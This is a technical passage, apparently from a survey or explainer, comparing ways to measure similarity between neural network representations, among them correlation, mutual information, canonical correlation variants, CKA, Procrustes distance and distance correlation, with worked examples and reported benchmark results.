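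The eight best pairs are a weak test of anything beyond this because their correlations are close to 1. Their relation is almost linear, which leaves little nonlinear dependence to find. Mutual information is most likely to give different results from correlation for units without a good linear match. For conv1 and conv2, Li and colleagues show the eight worst matches by mutual information but do not report how many are also among the worst by correlation. For conv3 to conv5, where most units had no match above 0.5, they show no mutual information matches.

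Nonlinear relations between units are easy to construct from ordinary network components. Suppose a filter for vertical edges produces a Gaussian value *z* with mean zero, positive for light-to-dark edges and negative for dark-to-light ones. A unit in one network outputs max(*z*, 0), and a unit in another outputs max(−*z*, 0). Each is active on half of the inputs, and they are never active together. Their correlation is −0.47, so a search for the highest correlation would rank this pair below any pair with a positive correlation. Yet their mutual information is exactly 1 bit, because the output of either unit determines the sign of *z*. Two Gaussian units would need a correlation of 0.87 to have the same mutual information.

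Whether these two units should count as a match depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone looking for the same feature in both networks should reject the pair because the units respond to opposite edges, but the pair is still relevant to whether the second network has information that the first one has. A high correlation is good evidence that two networks have learned the same feature, but a low one is poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

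### Information that no single unit carries

Even if correlation and mutual information agreed on every pair of units, the pairwise values would not determine how similar two layers are. Let *u* and *v* be independent fair bits, and let a third unit compute *u* xor *v*, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise.

| *u* | *v* | *u* xor *v* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
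| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each combination of *u* and *u* xor *v* occurs with probability 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2. The two are therefore independent and share 0 bits, and the same holds for *v*. But together, *u* and *v* determine the third unit completely:

$$I(u,v;\,u\oplus v)=H(u\oplus v)-H(u\oplus v\mid u,v)=1-0=1\text{ bit}$$

In the earlier example, each bit alone provided half a bit of information about the sum *u* + *v*, but here it provides none. Correlation and mutual information are both zero for every pair of units.

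The effect can extend to entire layers. If *t* is a third independent fair bit, one layer could have the units (*u*, *v*, *t*) and another the units (*u* xor *v*, *v* xor *t*, *u* xor *v* xor *t*). All nine pairs of units across the layers have zero correlation and zero mutual information, yet each layer determines the other. In the second layer, the xor of the first and third units is *t*, the xor of the second and third is *u*, and the xor of *u* with the first unit is *v*. The layers therefore share 3 bits of information, which is all that either contains. Canonical correlation analysis would also give zero here because it combines units only linearly.

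Li and colleagues also looked beyond pairs, but only at linear combinations. They trained a linear map to predict each unit of one network from the units of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A good trade-off between accuracy and sparsity took about 4.7 units per prediction in conv1 and about 2.5 in conv2. In the three deeper layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, with a squared error between 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.17 in conv1. The strongest penalty they tried gave an error of about 0.5 in every layer.

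They offer two possible reasons, that the deeper representations are unique to each network or that training failed to find the best map. The second has some support, because a mild penalty lowered the error in every layer, which suggests that the unpenalized maps were not the best possible. A third possibility is a nonlinear relation like the one in the xor example, where no linear combination of *u* and *v* predicts *u* xor *v* better than always guessing one half.

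### Matching in language models

Researchers have since matched units in language models too, mostly by correlation. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), which cites Li and colleagues as an inspiration, compares five GPT-2 models. It finds each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each other model, averages these values, and subtracts a baseline computed after a rotation that mixes the neurons. The baseline is needed because, with so many candidates, some correlation will be fairly high by chance or because the layers are broadly alike. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

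Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, extended the search to language models of up to about 30 billion parameters. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated counterpart, however weak the correlation. The number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give only about four times as many matches, so matched neurons make up a smaller share of larger models.

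The matches are unlikely to be an artefact of the matching rule. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model, so that the activations no longer corresponded, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. One matched neuron that responded to JavaScript was also highly selective. When used as a filter on code in six programming languages, it identified the JavaScript functions with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript.

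Many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so other researchers match features found by sparse autoencoders instead. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. But the features depend on the autoencoder's training run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two runs with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features, although it compared the features' weights rather than their activations.

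Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about stability in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained dictionaries of different sizes on two text-embedding models and matched features one-to-one, requiring an activation correlation of at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of size 4,096, 59.7% of features for one model and 66.4% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. If features were either on or off and each active on 1% of texts, a correlation of 0.7 would mean that about 70% of their activations coincided.

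Correlation between sparse features can therefore mainly reflect whether they switch on together. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *SharedSAE*, where they trained one dictionary for four language models. When the features that could be active were selected jointly across the models, an older method produced the highest correlations, partly because joint selection forced features to switch on together. When they were selected separately for each model, the new method produced the highest correlations, 1.8 times those between separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards.

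None of these works uses mutual information to choose its matches. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) pairs features by Pearson correlation before comparing whole sets of them, so features with a purely nonlinear relation are unlikely to be paired. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) also uses correlation, in a score from earlier work that extends one-to-one matching to layers of unequal size. Dravid and colleagues varied the amount of data and the strictness of the matching rule, but kept the same measure. Their theoretical model does include mutual information, but only for Gaussian signals, where a single signal-to-noise ratio determines both mutual information and correlation.

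Some checks go partly beyond linear relations. Ognev and colleagues also counted how often different models activated the same features on the same text. These counts don't depend on how the sizes of the activations are related, but they would still miss the two opposite edge detectors, which are never active together. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tests whether the sparse features of two models are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated, though it describes the experiment as being about correlation.

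One reason to prefer correlation is that it takes less computation, which is the reason Li and colleagues gave for using it. The largest models that Dravid and colleagues compared have about 2 million neurons each, which makes about 4 trillion possible pairs. Matrix multiplication computes all the correlations efficiently, while the histogram method needs a separate table of up to 441 cells for every pair. A test could use less computation by estimating mutual information only for neurons without a good linear match, and only on a sample of candidate partners.

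## Comparing whole layers with canonical correlation and kernel alignment

Matching units one at a time misses anything a layer represents jointly across several units. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares whole layers, and *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to apply it to deep networks. The paper treats a unit as its column of *n* activations and a layer as the subspace spanned by these columns, which contains every weighted sum of the units. If the next layer is fully connected, it begins by taking weighted sums of these units, so it can use only what is in this subspace. Applying an invertible linear map to the units, which the next layer's weights can undo, changes neither the subspace nor the canonical correlations.

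### SVCCA and projection weighting

The plain mean of the canonical correlations gives every direction equal weight. Suppose two layers of 200 units each share 50 directions exactly, while their other 150 directions hold faint, unrelated noise. With plenty of data, the mean is 50/200, or 0.25, even if the shared directions carry nearly all the variance.

SVCCA (singular vector CCA) drops the low-variance directions before running CCA. A singular value decomposition of each layer finds its principal directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. SVCCA keeps the leading directions that explain 99% of the variance, runs CCA between the two reduced layers, and averages the correlations. In the example, this removes the noise and raises the score to 1.

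Raghu and colleagues tested how much of a layer a network needs by restricting a 512-unit layer to its top 25 SVCCA directions. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, kept nearly the same accuracy without retraining. They needed far more individual units than directions to keep their accuracy. In one layer, even 100 well-chosen units did not match the accuracy achieved with the first 20 directions. Each useful direction is therefore spread over several units, which is one reason one-to-one matching can find so little in common between networks.

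They compared every layer at many points during training with its own final state. Their main finding was that layers near the input settled first, with the very top layers as an exception. They therefore tried freezing the lower layers progressively during training, which saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, thought that SVCCA still did not separate signal from noise well enough. They found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state kept changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed put, and the unsettled ones looked like noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

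$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\bigl|\langle h_i,\,a_j\rangle\bigr|$$

Here *aⱼ* is unit *j*'s column in *A*, and *hᵢ* is the *i*-th canonical variable of *A*, the weighted sum of units that CCA found, scaled to length 1. A canonical variable gets more weight if many units express it strongly. If two canonical variables have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 9 and 1, the plain mean of the correlations is 0.5 and PWCCA is 0.82. The weights come from *A* alone, so swapping the layers can change the score.

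Morcos and colleagues used PWCCA to compare networks that generalize with networks that memorize. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five on the same images with randomly permuted labels, which a network can only memorize. In the early layers, the generalizing networks were as similar to one another as the memorizing networks were. In the later layers, the generalizing networks were much more similar to one another, and a memorizing network differed as much from another memorizing network as from a generalizing one. Unweighted CCA gave the same overall pattern but did not show that the generalizing networks become more similar again in their last two layers.

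### Why wide layers defeat these measures

Kornblith and colleagues proved that ignoring all invertible linear maps has a price. Let *A* and *B* be *n* × *p* matrices of rank *n*, which requires at least as many units as examples. Let *s* be any index that stays the same when an invertible linear map acts on its first argument. Their Theorem 1 then gives, for every third layer *C*,

$$s(A,C)=s(B,C)$$

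To prove this, we use the fact that the *n* rows of *A* are linearly independent. Adding *p* − *n* rows below them to complete a basis gives a square invertible matrix *A′*. We extend *B* to *B′* in the same way. The matrix *M* = *A′*⁻¹*B′* is then invertible and satisfies *A′M* = *B′*. The top *n* rows of that equation are *AM* = *B*, so *s(B,C)* = *s(AM,C)* = *s(A,C)*.

With that many units, a linear map can move each example wherever it likes, independently of the others. Take three images, two of cats and one of a truck. One layer may place the cats side by side, and another may place one of the cats next to the truck, but with three or more units and independent rows, some invertible map turns the first arrangement into the second. Choosing *C* = *A* makes the consequence plain, because *s(B,A)* then equals *s(A,A)*: every full-rank layer of that width is as similar to *A* as *A* is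 to itself. (Centering the columns lowers the highest possible rank to *n* − 1, and the same thing happens there.)

Canonical correlation can make unrelated layers look similar well before the number of units reaches the number of examples. For two unrelated Gaussian layers, the mean squared canonical correlation averages *q*/(*n* − 1), where *q* is the width of the wider layer and *n* is the number of examples. If the wider layer has 500 units, the average is about 0.5 with 1,000 examples and 0.05 with 10,000. Convolutional layers often have tens of thousands of activations per image, and some have more than the training set has examples.

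More data would cure this problem, but it would not answer Kornblith and colleagues' other objection, that training is sensitive to scale. A linear model shows how strong the effect can be. When gradient descent with step size η fits a linear model, the error along a principal direction with variance λ shrinks at each step by the factor

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

With a learning rate of η = 0.5, 0.1% of the error remains after ten steps along a direction with variance 1, and 95% remains along a direction with variance 0.01. Stretching the input changes these variances, and so changes the order in which the model learns the directions.

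Kornblith and colleagues add that scale is useful in practice. Distances between examples depend mostly on the largest principal components, and they work well enough for applications such as transferring the style of one image to another. An index that ignores stretching gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest.

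### Linear CKA as weighted canonical correlation

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from examples instead of units. For a centered layer *A*, the product *AAᵀ* is an *n* × *n* table whose entry (*i*, *j*) is the dot product of the representations of examples *i* and *j*, and so measures how alike the layer makes them. The table for *B* has the same size even if *B* has a different number of units. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products and normalizes:

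$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\langle AA^{\top},\,BB^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert AA^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^{\top}\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F}$$

The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA lies between 0 and 1. In the second form, the numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of *A* and every unit of *B*, so comparing examples gives the same number as comparing units. For layers with one unit each, CKA is the squared correlation. In the five-value example, it is 0.89 for the cube and zero for the square and the scramble.

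To see the connection with CCA, write each table as a sum over principal directions. Let *uᵢ* be the *i*-th principal pattern of *A* across the examples, with length 1, and λᵢ the variance it explains (up to a constant factor). Let *vⱼ* and μⱼ be the same for *B*. Then *AAᵀ* = Σ λᵢ*uᵢuᵢᵀ*, and substituting this and the matching sum for *B* gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

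Replacing every λ and μ with 1 turns the formula into the mean squared canonical correlation for two layers of equal width. Linear CKA is therefore CCA with each pair of directions weighted by the variance the two directions explain.

The weights can affect CKA more than the number of directions the layers share. Suppose each layer has one large direction and one small direction with a tenth of the variance. Also suppose the layers share one of these directions and their other directions are unrelated. The mean squared canonical correlation is 0.5 whichever direction they share, but CKA is about 0.99 if they share the large one and about 0.01 if they share the small one.

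### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures on a case where they thought the answer was obvious. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were in the same position. They left out the final layer of class scores.

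| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the normalization | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Linear regression predicts the units of one layer from those of the other and measures similarity by the share of variance explained. It weights directions by variance in only one of the two layers, which places it between CCA and CKA, and its results also fall between theirs. Changing the share of variance that SVCCA keeps did not help.

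Guessing among nine candidate layers would be right about 11% of the time, so most of the CCA measures did no better than chance and the plain mean did much worse. Width is a likely reason. The first layers of these networks produce 16,384 activations per image, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. By the Gaussian formula, a layer this wide would have a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.33 even with an unrelated layer. A search for the highest score therefore tends to return a wide layer, whether or not it is the corresponding one.

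The results on transformers support this explanation. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models whose encoders have 12 sublayers of equal width, using 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) as examples. They read the activations at four points within each sublayer. Every measure now beat the 8% expected from guessing, with accuracies between 36.9% and 98.1%. Mean squared canonical correlation, at 88% to 95%, beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The 99.3% accuracy is strong evidence for CKA on convolutional networks whose layers differ greatly in width, but it doesn't show that CKA is better everywhere.

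CKA revealed a pattern in the transformers that CCA could not. The sublayers alternate between attention, which moves information between tokens, and feed-forward computation. After a step that rescales each unit separately, CKA showed that sublayers of the same kind resembled one another. CCA is unaffected by such rescaling, so its scores were exactly the same before and after that step.

### The reply from Ding and colleagues

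The layer-matching test assumes that layers in the same position are similar, and it checks only whether a measure identifies those layers as similar. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a measure should also respond to changes that affect what one can do with a representation and ignore changes that don't. They found that PWCCA and CKA each fail one of these two requirements.

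PWCCA is too sensitive to the random starting weights. Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models (early transformer language models) that differed only in random seed. PWCCA placed layer 7 of the first model further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer in the first. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

CKA in turn misses damage outside the largest principal components. Ding and colleagues deleted the components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative film reviews from the remaining components. The probe was right 80% of the time on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing. They counted a deletion as detectable once the distance from the original layer exceeded the usual distance between layers trained from different random seeds.

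| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The orthogonal Procrustes distance, an older measure, rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain:

$$d(A,B)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert B-AQ\rVert_F^2$$

The Procrustes distance ignores the same rotations as CKA but gives more relative weight to directions with little spread (standard deviation). Ding and colleagues show this for two layers that have the same principal directions and differ only in their spread along them. The Procrustes distance adds up the squared differences between the two layers' spreads. CKA multiplies their squared spreads, so a direction with a tenth of another's spread in both layers contributes one ten-thousandth as much to its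 numerator. CCA ignores differences in spread.

Ding and colleagues then tested similarity measures with a benchmark instead of relying on intuition. They collected representations that differed in some respect, took the most accurate one as a reference, and checked whether representations further from it by a given measure also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations for four of their tests on BERT models, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly.

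| What varied, and the accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth; sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components; sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed; sentences that defeat word-overlap shortcuts | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds; sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The third row complicates the case against PWCCA. It covers 100 models that came from a single pretrained BERT and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning, the shorter training on a particular task that follows pretraining. Their accuracy was about the same on ordinary test sentences but ranged from zero to almost 60% on difficult ones. PWCCA tracked these differences best. Some of what looks like initialization noise is therefore a real difference in behaviour that CKA is less sensitive to.

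Procrustes never came far behind the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it for that consistency. Its average advantage was small. Across all the language tests, the mean rank correlations were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. None of the measures tested on image classifiers predicted how well the classifiers would perform on corrupted images. PWCCA could not be used in the image tests because the layers had more units than there were examples.

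*ReSi* (2024), a later benchmark, also compares similarity measures with model behaviour. It adds a second kind of test, in which a measure succeeds if it separates groups of models built to be similar within each group and different across groups.

### Similarity by chance

Theorem 1 does not apply to CKA, but CKA also has trouble with wide layers and few examples. The diagonal of *AAᵀ* holds the squared length of each example's representation, which is positive in every layer. Multiplying two such diagonals therefore gives a positive sum even if the layers have nothing in common. Entries off the diagonal have mixed signs and tend to cancel. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the resulting baseline grows with the ratio of units to examples. For unrelated Gaussian layers that vary equally in all *d* directions, it works out at about

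$$\frac{d}{n+d}$$

So two unrelated layers with as many units as examples would score about 0.5. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary much more in some directions than in others.

The usual correction, debiased CKA, leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the remaining sums. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) shows why it is needed. Adding random noise to averaged token representations, or shuffling which examples belonged together, raised ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA, even though both changes destroy real correspondence.

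Searching for the best match between layers also inflates similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. The highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs compared, so deep models look more alike than shallow ones even if no two layers are related. Debiasing each score does not remove this effect.

Gröger and colleagues deal with both problems by shuffling. They permute the examples of one model so that the rows no longer correspond, recompute the score many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

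$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, the maximum is also taken in every shuffle, so that the threshold accounts for the search over pairs.

The correction changes a well-known result. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations converge as the models grow, even between image and text models. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, it reduced the correlation from 0.89 to 0.39, so the measure that Ding and colleagues favoured has the same weakness.

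One kind of similarity remained, as measured by mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which counts how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its chance level is 10/1,023 regardless of width, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that larger models become more alike in which examples are close to one another, but not in the distances between them. They note that their method measures evidence for convergence and can't prove its absence.

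When only some of the neurons are available, the bias goes the other way. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied this for brain recordings, where electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells. The usual debiasing corrects for the limited number of inputs. But the denominator of CKA compares each layer with itself, and in that comparison every recorded neuron also meets itself. This makes the denominator too large and the score too low. For samples of *p* and *q* neurons, the debiased score averages approximately

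$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_A-1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_B-1}{q}\right)}}$$

The effective dimensionality γ is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which equals *d* if the variance is spread evenly over *d* directions. If two identical populations have an effective dimensionality of 300 and we record 200 neurons from each, the expected score is 0.40 instead of 1. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that also leaves out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. We can usually record every unit in an artificial network, so this bias matters mainly for comparisons with brains or for analyses that sample units to save memory.

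Even the improved estimator keeps a small bias, because CKA is a ratio with a square root in it. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They turn to the squared distance between the two tables of similarities:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\langle K_A,K_A\rangle+\langle K_B,K_B\rangle-2\,\langle K_A,K_B\rangle$$

Here *K_A* and *K_B* are the centered tables averaged over units, and the brackets denote averages over pairs of inputs. This quantity does have an unbiased estimator. Its variance is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/*n* + 1/*p* + 1/*q*. The rate does not get worse for complicated inputs such as natural images. With 10,000 images and 100 neurons per system, ε is 0.0201, of which the neurons account for 0.02, so showing more images would barely lower the bound.

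The drawback is that the distance is not normalized, so doubling all the activations of one layer changes it. Xiong and colleagues say they are not recommending the distance over other measures in general.

### Kernels, distances and mutual information

All the versions of CKA so far rest on dot products, so they see only linear relations between units. CKA also works with other measures of similarity between examples, known as kernels. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

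$$k(a_i,a_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert a_i-a_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

In this formula, *aᵢ* and *aⱼ* are the representations of two examples. The kernel is near 1 when they are close together and near 0 when they are far apart, and σ sets the distance scale. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples. In the layer-matching test on convolutional networks, RBF CKA found the correct layer 80.6% of the time with a fraction of 0.2, 99.1% with 0.4 and 99.3% with 0.8. Linear CKA also reached 99.3%, so the nonlinear kernel gave no improvement there. On the transformers, however, the best RBF setting beat linear CKA at all four points.

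The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

*K* and *L* are the kernel tables of the two layers, and multiplying by *H* centers them. Statisticians introduced HSIC as a test of independence. With a linear kernel, it is the sum of the squared covariances between the two layers' units, which can be zero even when the layers are dependent. With an RBF kernel and unlimited data, HSIC, like mutual information, is zero only if the layers are independent. But Kornblith and colleagues stress that HSIC is not an estimator of mutual information, and the nonzero values of the two measures are not on a common scale.

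Distance correlation belongs to the same family as CKA. It starts with one table per layer, containing the distances between every pair of examples. After both tables are centered, the average product of their matching entries is the squared distance covariance, which is equivalent to HSIC with a particular family of kernels. Normalizing this average as in CKA and taking the square root gives the distance correlation.

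The five-value example shows how distance correlation differs from the two measures used there:

| Unit compared with *x* | Correlation | Distance correlation | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| Square | 0 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| Scramble | 0 | 0.69 | 2.32 |

Distance correlation detects that the square and the scramble both depend on *x*. Mutual information is as high for the scramble as for an exact copy of *x*, but distance correlation is lower because it depends on which values lie close together. Of the 120 orderings of the five values, only the original and its reverse have a distance correlation of 1 with *x*.

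Distance correlation can also detect information that no single unit carries. For the two layers of three xor-related bits described earlier, the canonical correlations and linear CKA are zero, but the distance correlation is 0.74. If we recoded one layer with a different permutation of its eight activation vectors, the distance correlation would change, but the mutual information would still be 3 bits.

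## Mutual information between whole layers of small networks

If a network has only a few possible inputs, the mutual information between whole layers is easy to calculate, because one can run every input and count how often each activation pattern occurs. A three-person team tried this in a research sprint at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to define what it means for two networks to do the same thing internally.

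The sprint started from an informal argument that training favours compressed representations. If a network can store what it needs in fewer weights, the remaining weights can vary without much effect on performance, so training is more likely to end at such a solution. Making this precise requires a way to tell whether two settings of the weights use the same representation. The team reasoned that two procedures are alike if a simple translation links their steps. For example, someone solving a Rubik's cube who replaces every clockwise turn with three anticlockwise ones is still using the same method. An invertible map between the activations of two layers might be such a translation, and mutual information can detect it.

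The team first thought of measuring mutual information between the two networks themselves. But mutual information is defined between random variables, and trained networks are fixed, so they would have needed a distribution over networks, which they estimated would mean training billions of them. They compared layers instead, with the input as the source of randomness.

### The information ratio

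The team divided the mutual information of two layers by their joint entropy:

$$R(A,B)=\frac{I(A;B)}{H(A,B)}=\frac{I(A;B)}{I(A;B)+H(A\mid B)+H(B\mid A)}$$

The second form splits the joint entropy into the information the layers share and the information found in only one of them. The ratio is 1 exactly when both conditional entropies are zero. Each layer then determines the other, so there is a one-to-one map (a bijection) between the activation vectors that occur in the two layers. In a deterministic network, this is equivalent to Almudévar and Ortega's condition for two layers to carry the same information about the input.

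Suppose the inputs are the 32 sequences of five bits, all equally likely, and that layer *A* keeps only the first bit while layer *B* keeps all five. Then *H(A)* is 1 bit and *H(B)* is 5 bits. The joint entropy is also 5 bits because *B* determines *A*. The mutual information is 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 bit, and the ratio is 1/5, or 0.2. But if the task is to return the first bit and *B* stores each bit in its own unit, the next layer can compute the answer from either layer with a single weight.

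Two layers that keep all 32 inputs distinct score 1, regardless of how they compute or whether they are trained. For example, suppose a layer has one unit that adds up the five bits with random weights and passes the sum through a strictly increasing function. The 32 sums will almost certainly all differ, so this layer scores 1 against an exact copy of the input and against every trained layer that hasn't merged any inputs.

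So the ratio can be low for two layers that are equally useful for the task, and it can reach its maximum for two layers whose only similarity is that neither loses information about the input.

### First bits and random bits

The team trained networks on two tasks with five-bit inputs. In the simple task, the network had to return the first bit. In the complex task, it had to return a fixed, randomly chosen bit for each of the 32 possible inputs, so it could only memorize the answers. The team expected networks trained on the complex task to resemble one another more, because they thought there was only one way to memorize the answers but many ways to copy a bit.

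They compared corresponding layers across 20 networks per task and measured the mutual information between each layer and the input in 200 networks per task. Two activation vectors counted as the same if they differed by no more than 0.00001 per unit on average.

The lowest mutual information with the input was higher for the memorizing networks, so the first-bit networks seemed able to discard more information. Between corresponding final layers, the lowest value was again slightly higher for the memorizing networks, and the average may have been a few bits higher, although the team said they would have to check this. This was roughly what they had predicted, but the plots for the memorizing networks were also messier, and the team found it hard to tell whether the results supported their theory. On balance, they took the results as evidence against it, and as stronger evidence that they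 had designed the experiment badly.

Their main doubt was that information content was a proxy for what they cared about, both in the theory and in the predicted result. They also hadn't worked out beforehand how different outcomes should change their minds.

Information theory alone doesn't explain why a memorizing network would keep more information about the input. In either task, the output carries at most 1 bit, so no layer has to keep more than that. The explanation has to come from what a layer can compute. A first layer can drop the other four input bits by giving them zero weight, but it usually can't compute 32 arbitrary answers in one step, so it has to keep many inputs distinct until later layers can sort them.

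The tolerance may also have affected the results. One team member later said that they had chosen the loss at which a network counted as fully trained more or less arbitrarily, giving 0.001, 0.00001 and 0.0000001 as examples, and that the choice could matter a great deal. If the loss is a mean squared error, even the smallest of these values allows a typical output error of about 0.0003, which is thirty times the tolerance. A network could then answer correctly on all 16 inputs that begin with a 1 but still produce up to 16 outputs that count as different, so that it appears to carry all 5 bits through to the end.

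A fixed tolerance also makes the measure depend on scale. If all of a layer's activations were divided by a million, a later layer could undo the change, but the measured entropy would probably fall to zero because every vector would be within the tolerance of every other. Closeness also isn't transitive. If a unit outputs 0, 0.000008 and 0.000016 on three inputs, the first two outputs match and so do the last two, but the first and third do not. The rule therefore needs a further convention to define groups whose probabilities can be counted.

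To compare entire networks, the team averaged the ratio over all pairs made up of one layer from each network. They were not satisfied with this score because a network can score higher against another network than against itself. For example, suppose a network's three layers keep 5, 5 and 1 bits. Against itself, five of the nine pairs score 1 and four score 0.2, which averages 0.64. Against a network whose three layers all keep 5 bits, six pairs score 1 and three score 0.2, which averages 0.73.

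### Why the earliest layer always wins

Kornblith and colleagues dismissed mutual information partly because it gives every pair of layers in an invertible network the same score. They also pointed out that two layers with the same input cannot share more information than either shares with that input.

This bound may look harmless, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to match layers. Let *A* be any layer of one network. Let *B* be a layer of another network and *B⁻* the layer just before it, so that *B* is a function of *B⁻*. The data processing inequality, with *A* in the role of the input, gives

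$$I(A;B^-)\;\ge\;I(A;B)$$

Layer *A* therefore shares at least as much information with the earlier layer as with the later one. Repeating this step back to the input gives Kornblith and colleagues' bound. So the fifth layer of one network shares at least as much information with the first layer of another network as with that network's fifth layer. Raw mutual information can never single out the corresponding layer unless it is the first, because every earlier layer scores at least as high.

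Kornblith and colleagues did not include mutual information in their layer-matching test. If every layer of their convolutional networks lost some of the shared information, matching each layer to the one with the highest mutual information would always pick the first layer. This would be correct for one of the nine layers, the same accuracy as random guessing.

Dividing by the joint entropy can fix this. Suppose two networks each keep 5 bits in their first layer, the first 3 of those bits in their second, and only the first in their third. The table gives the mutual information in bits, followed by the information ratio.

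| | Second network, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, layer 1 | 5 (ratio 1) | 3 (0.6) | 1 (0.2) |
| Layer 2 | 3 (0.6) | 3 (1) | 1 (0.33) |
| Layer 3 | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0.33) | 1 (1) |

The last layer of the first network has the same mutual information with each of the second network's three layers. The ratio of mutual information to joint entropy is highest for the correct match, the second network's last layer, because the earlier layers also contain information that the last layer lacks, which increases the joint entropy.

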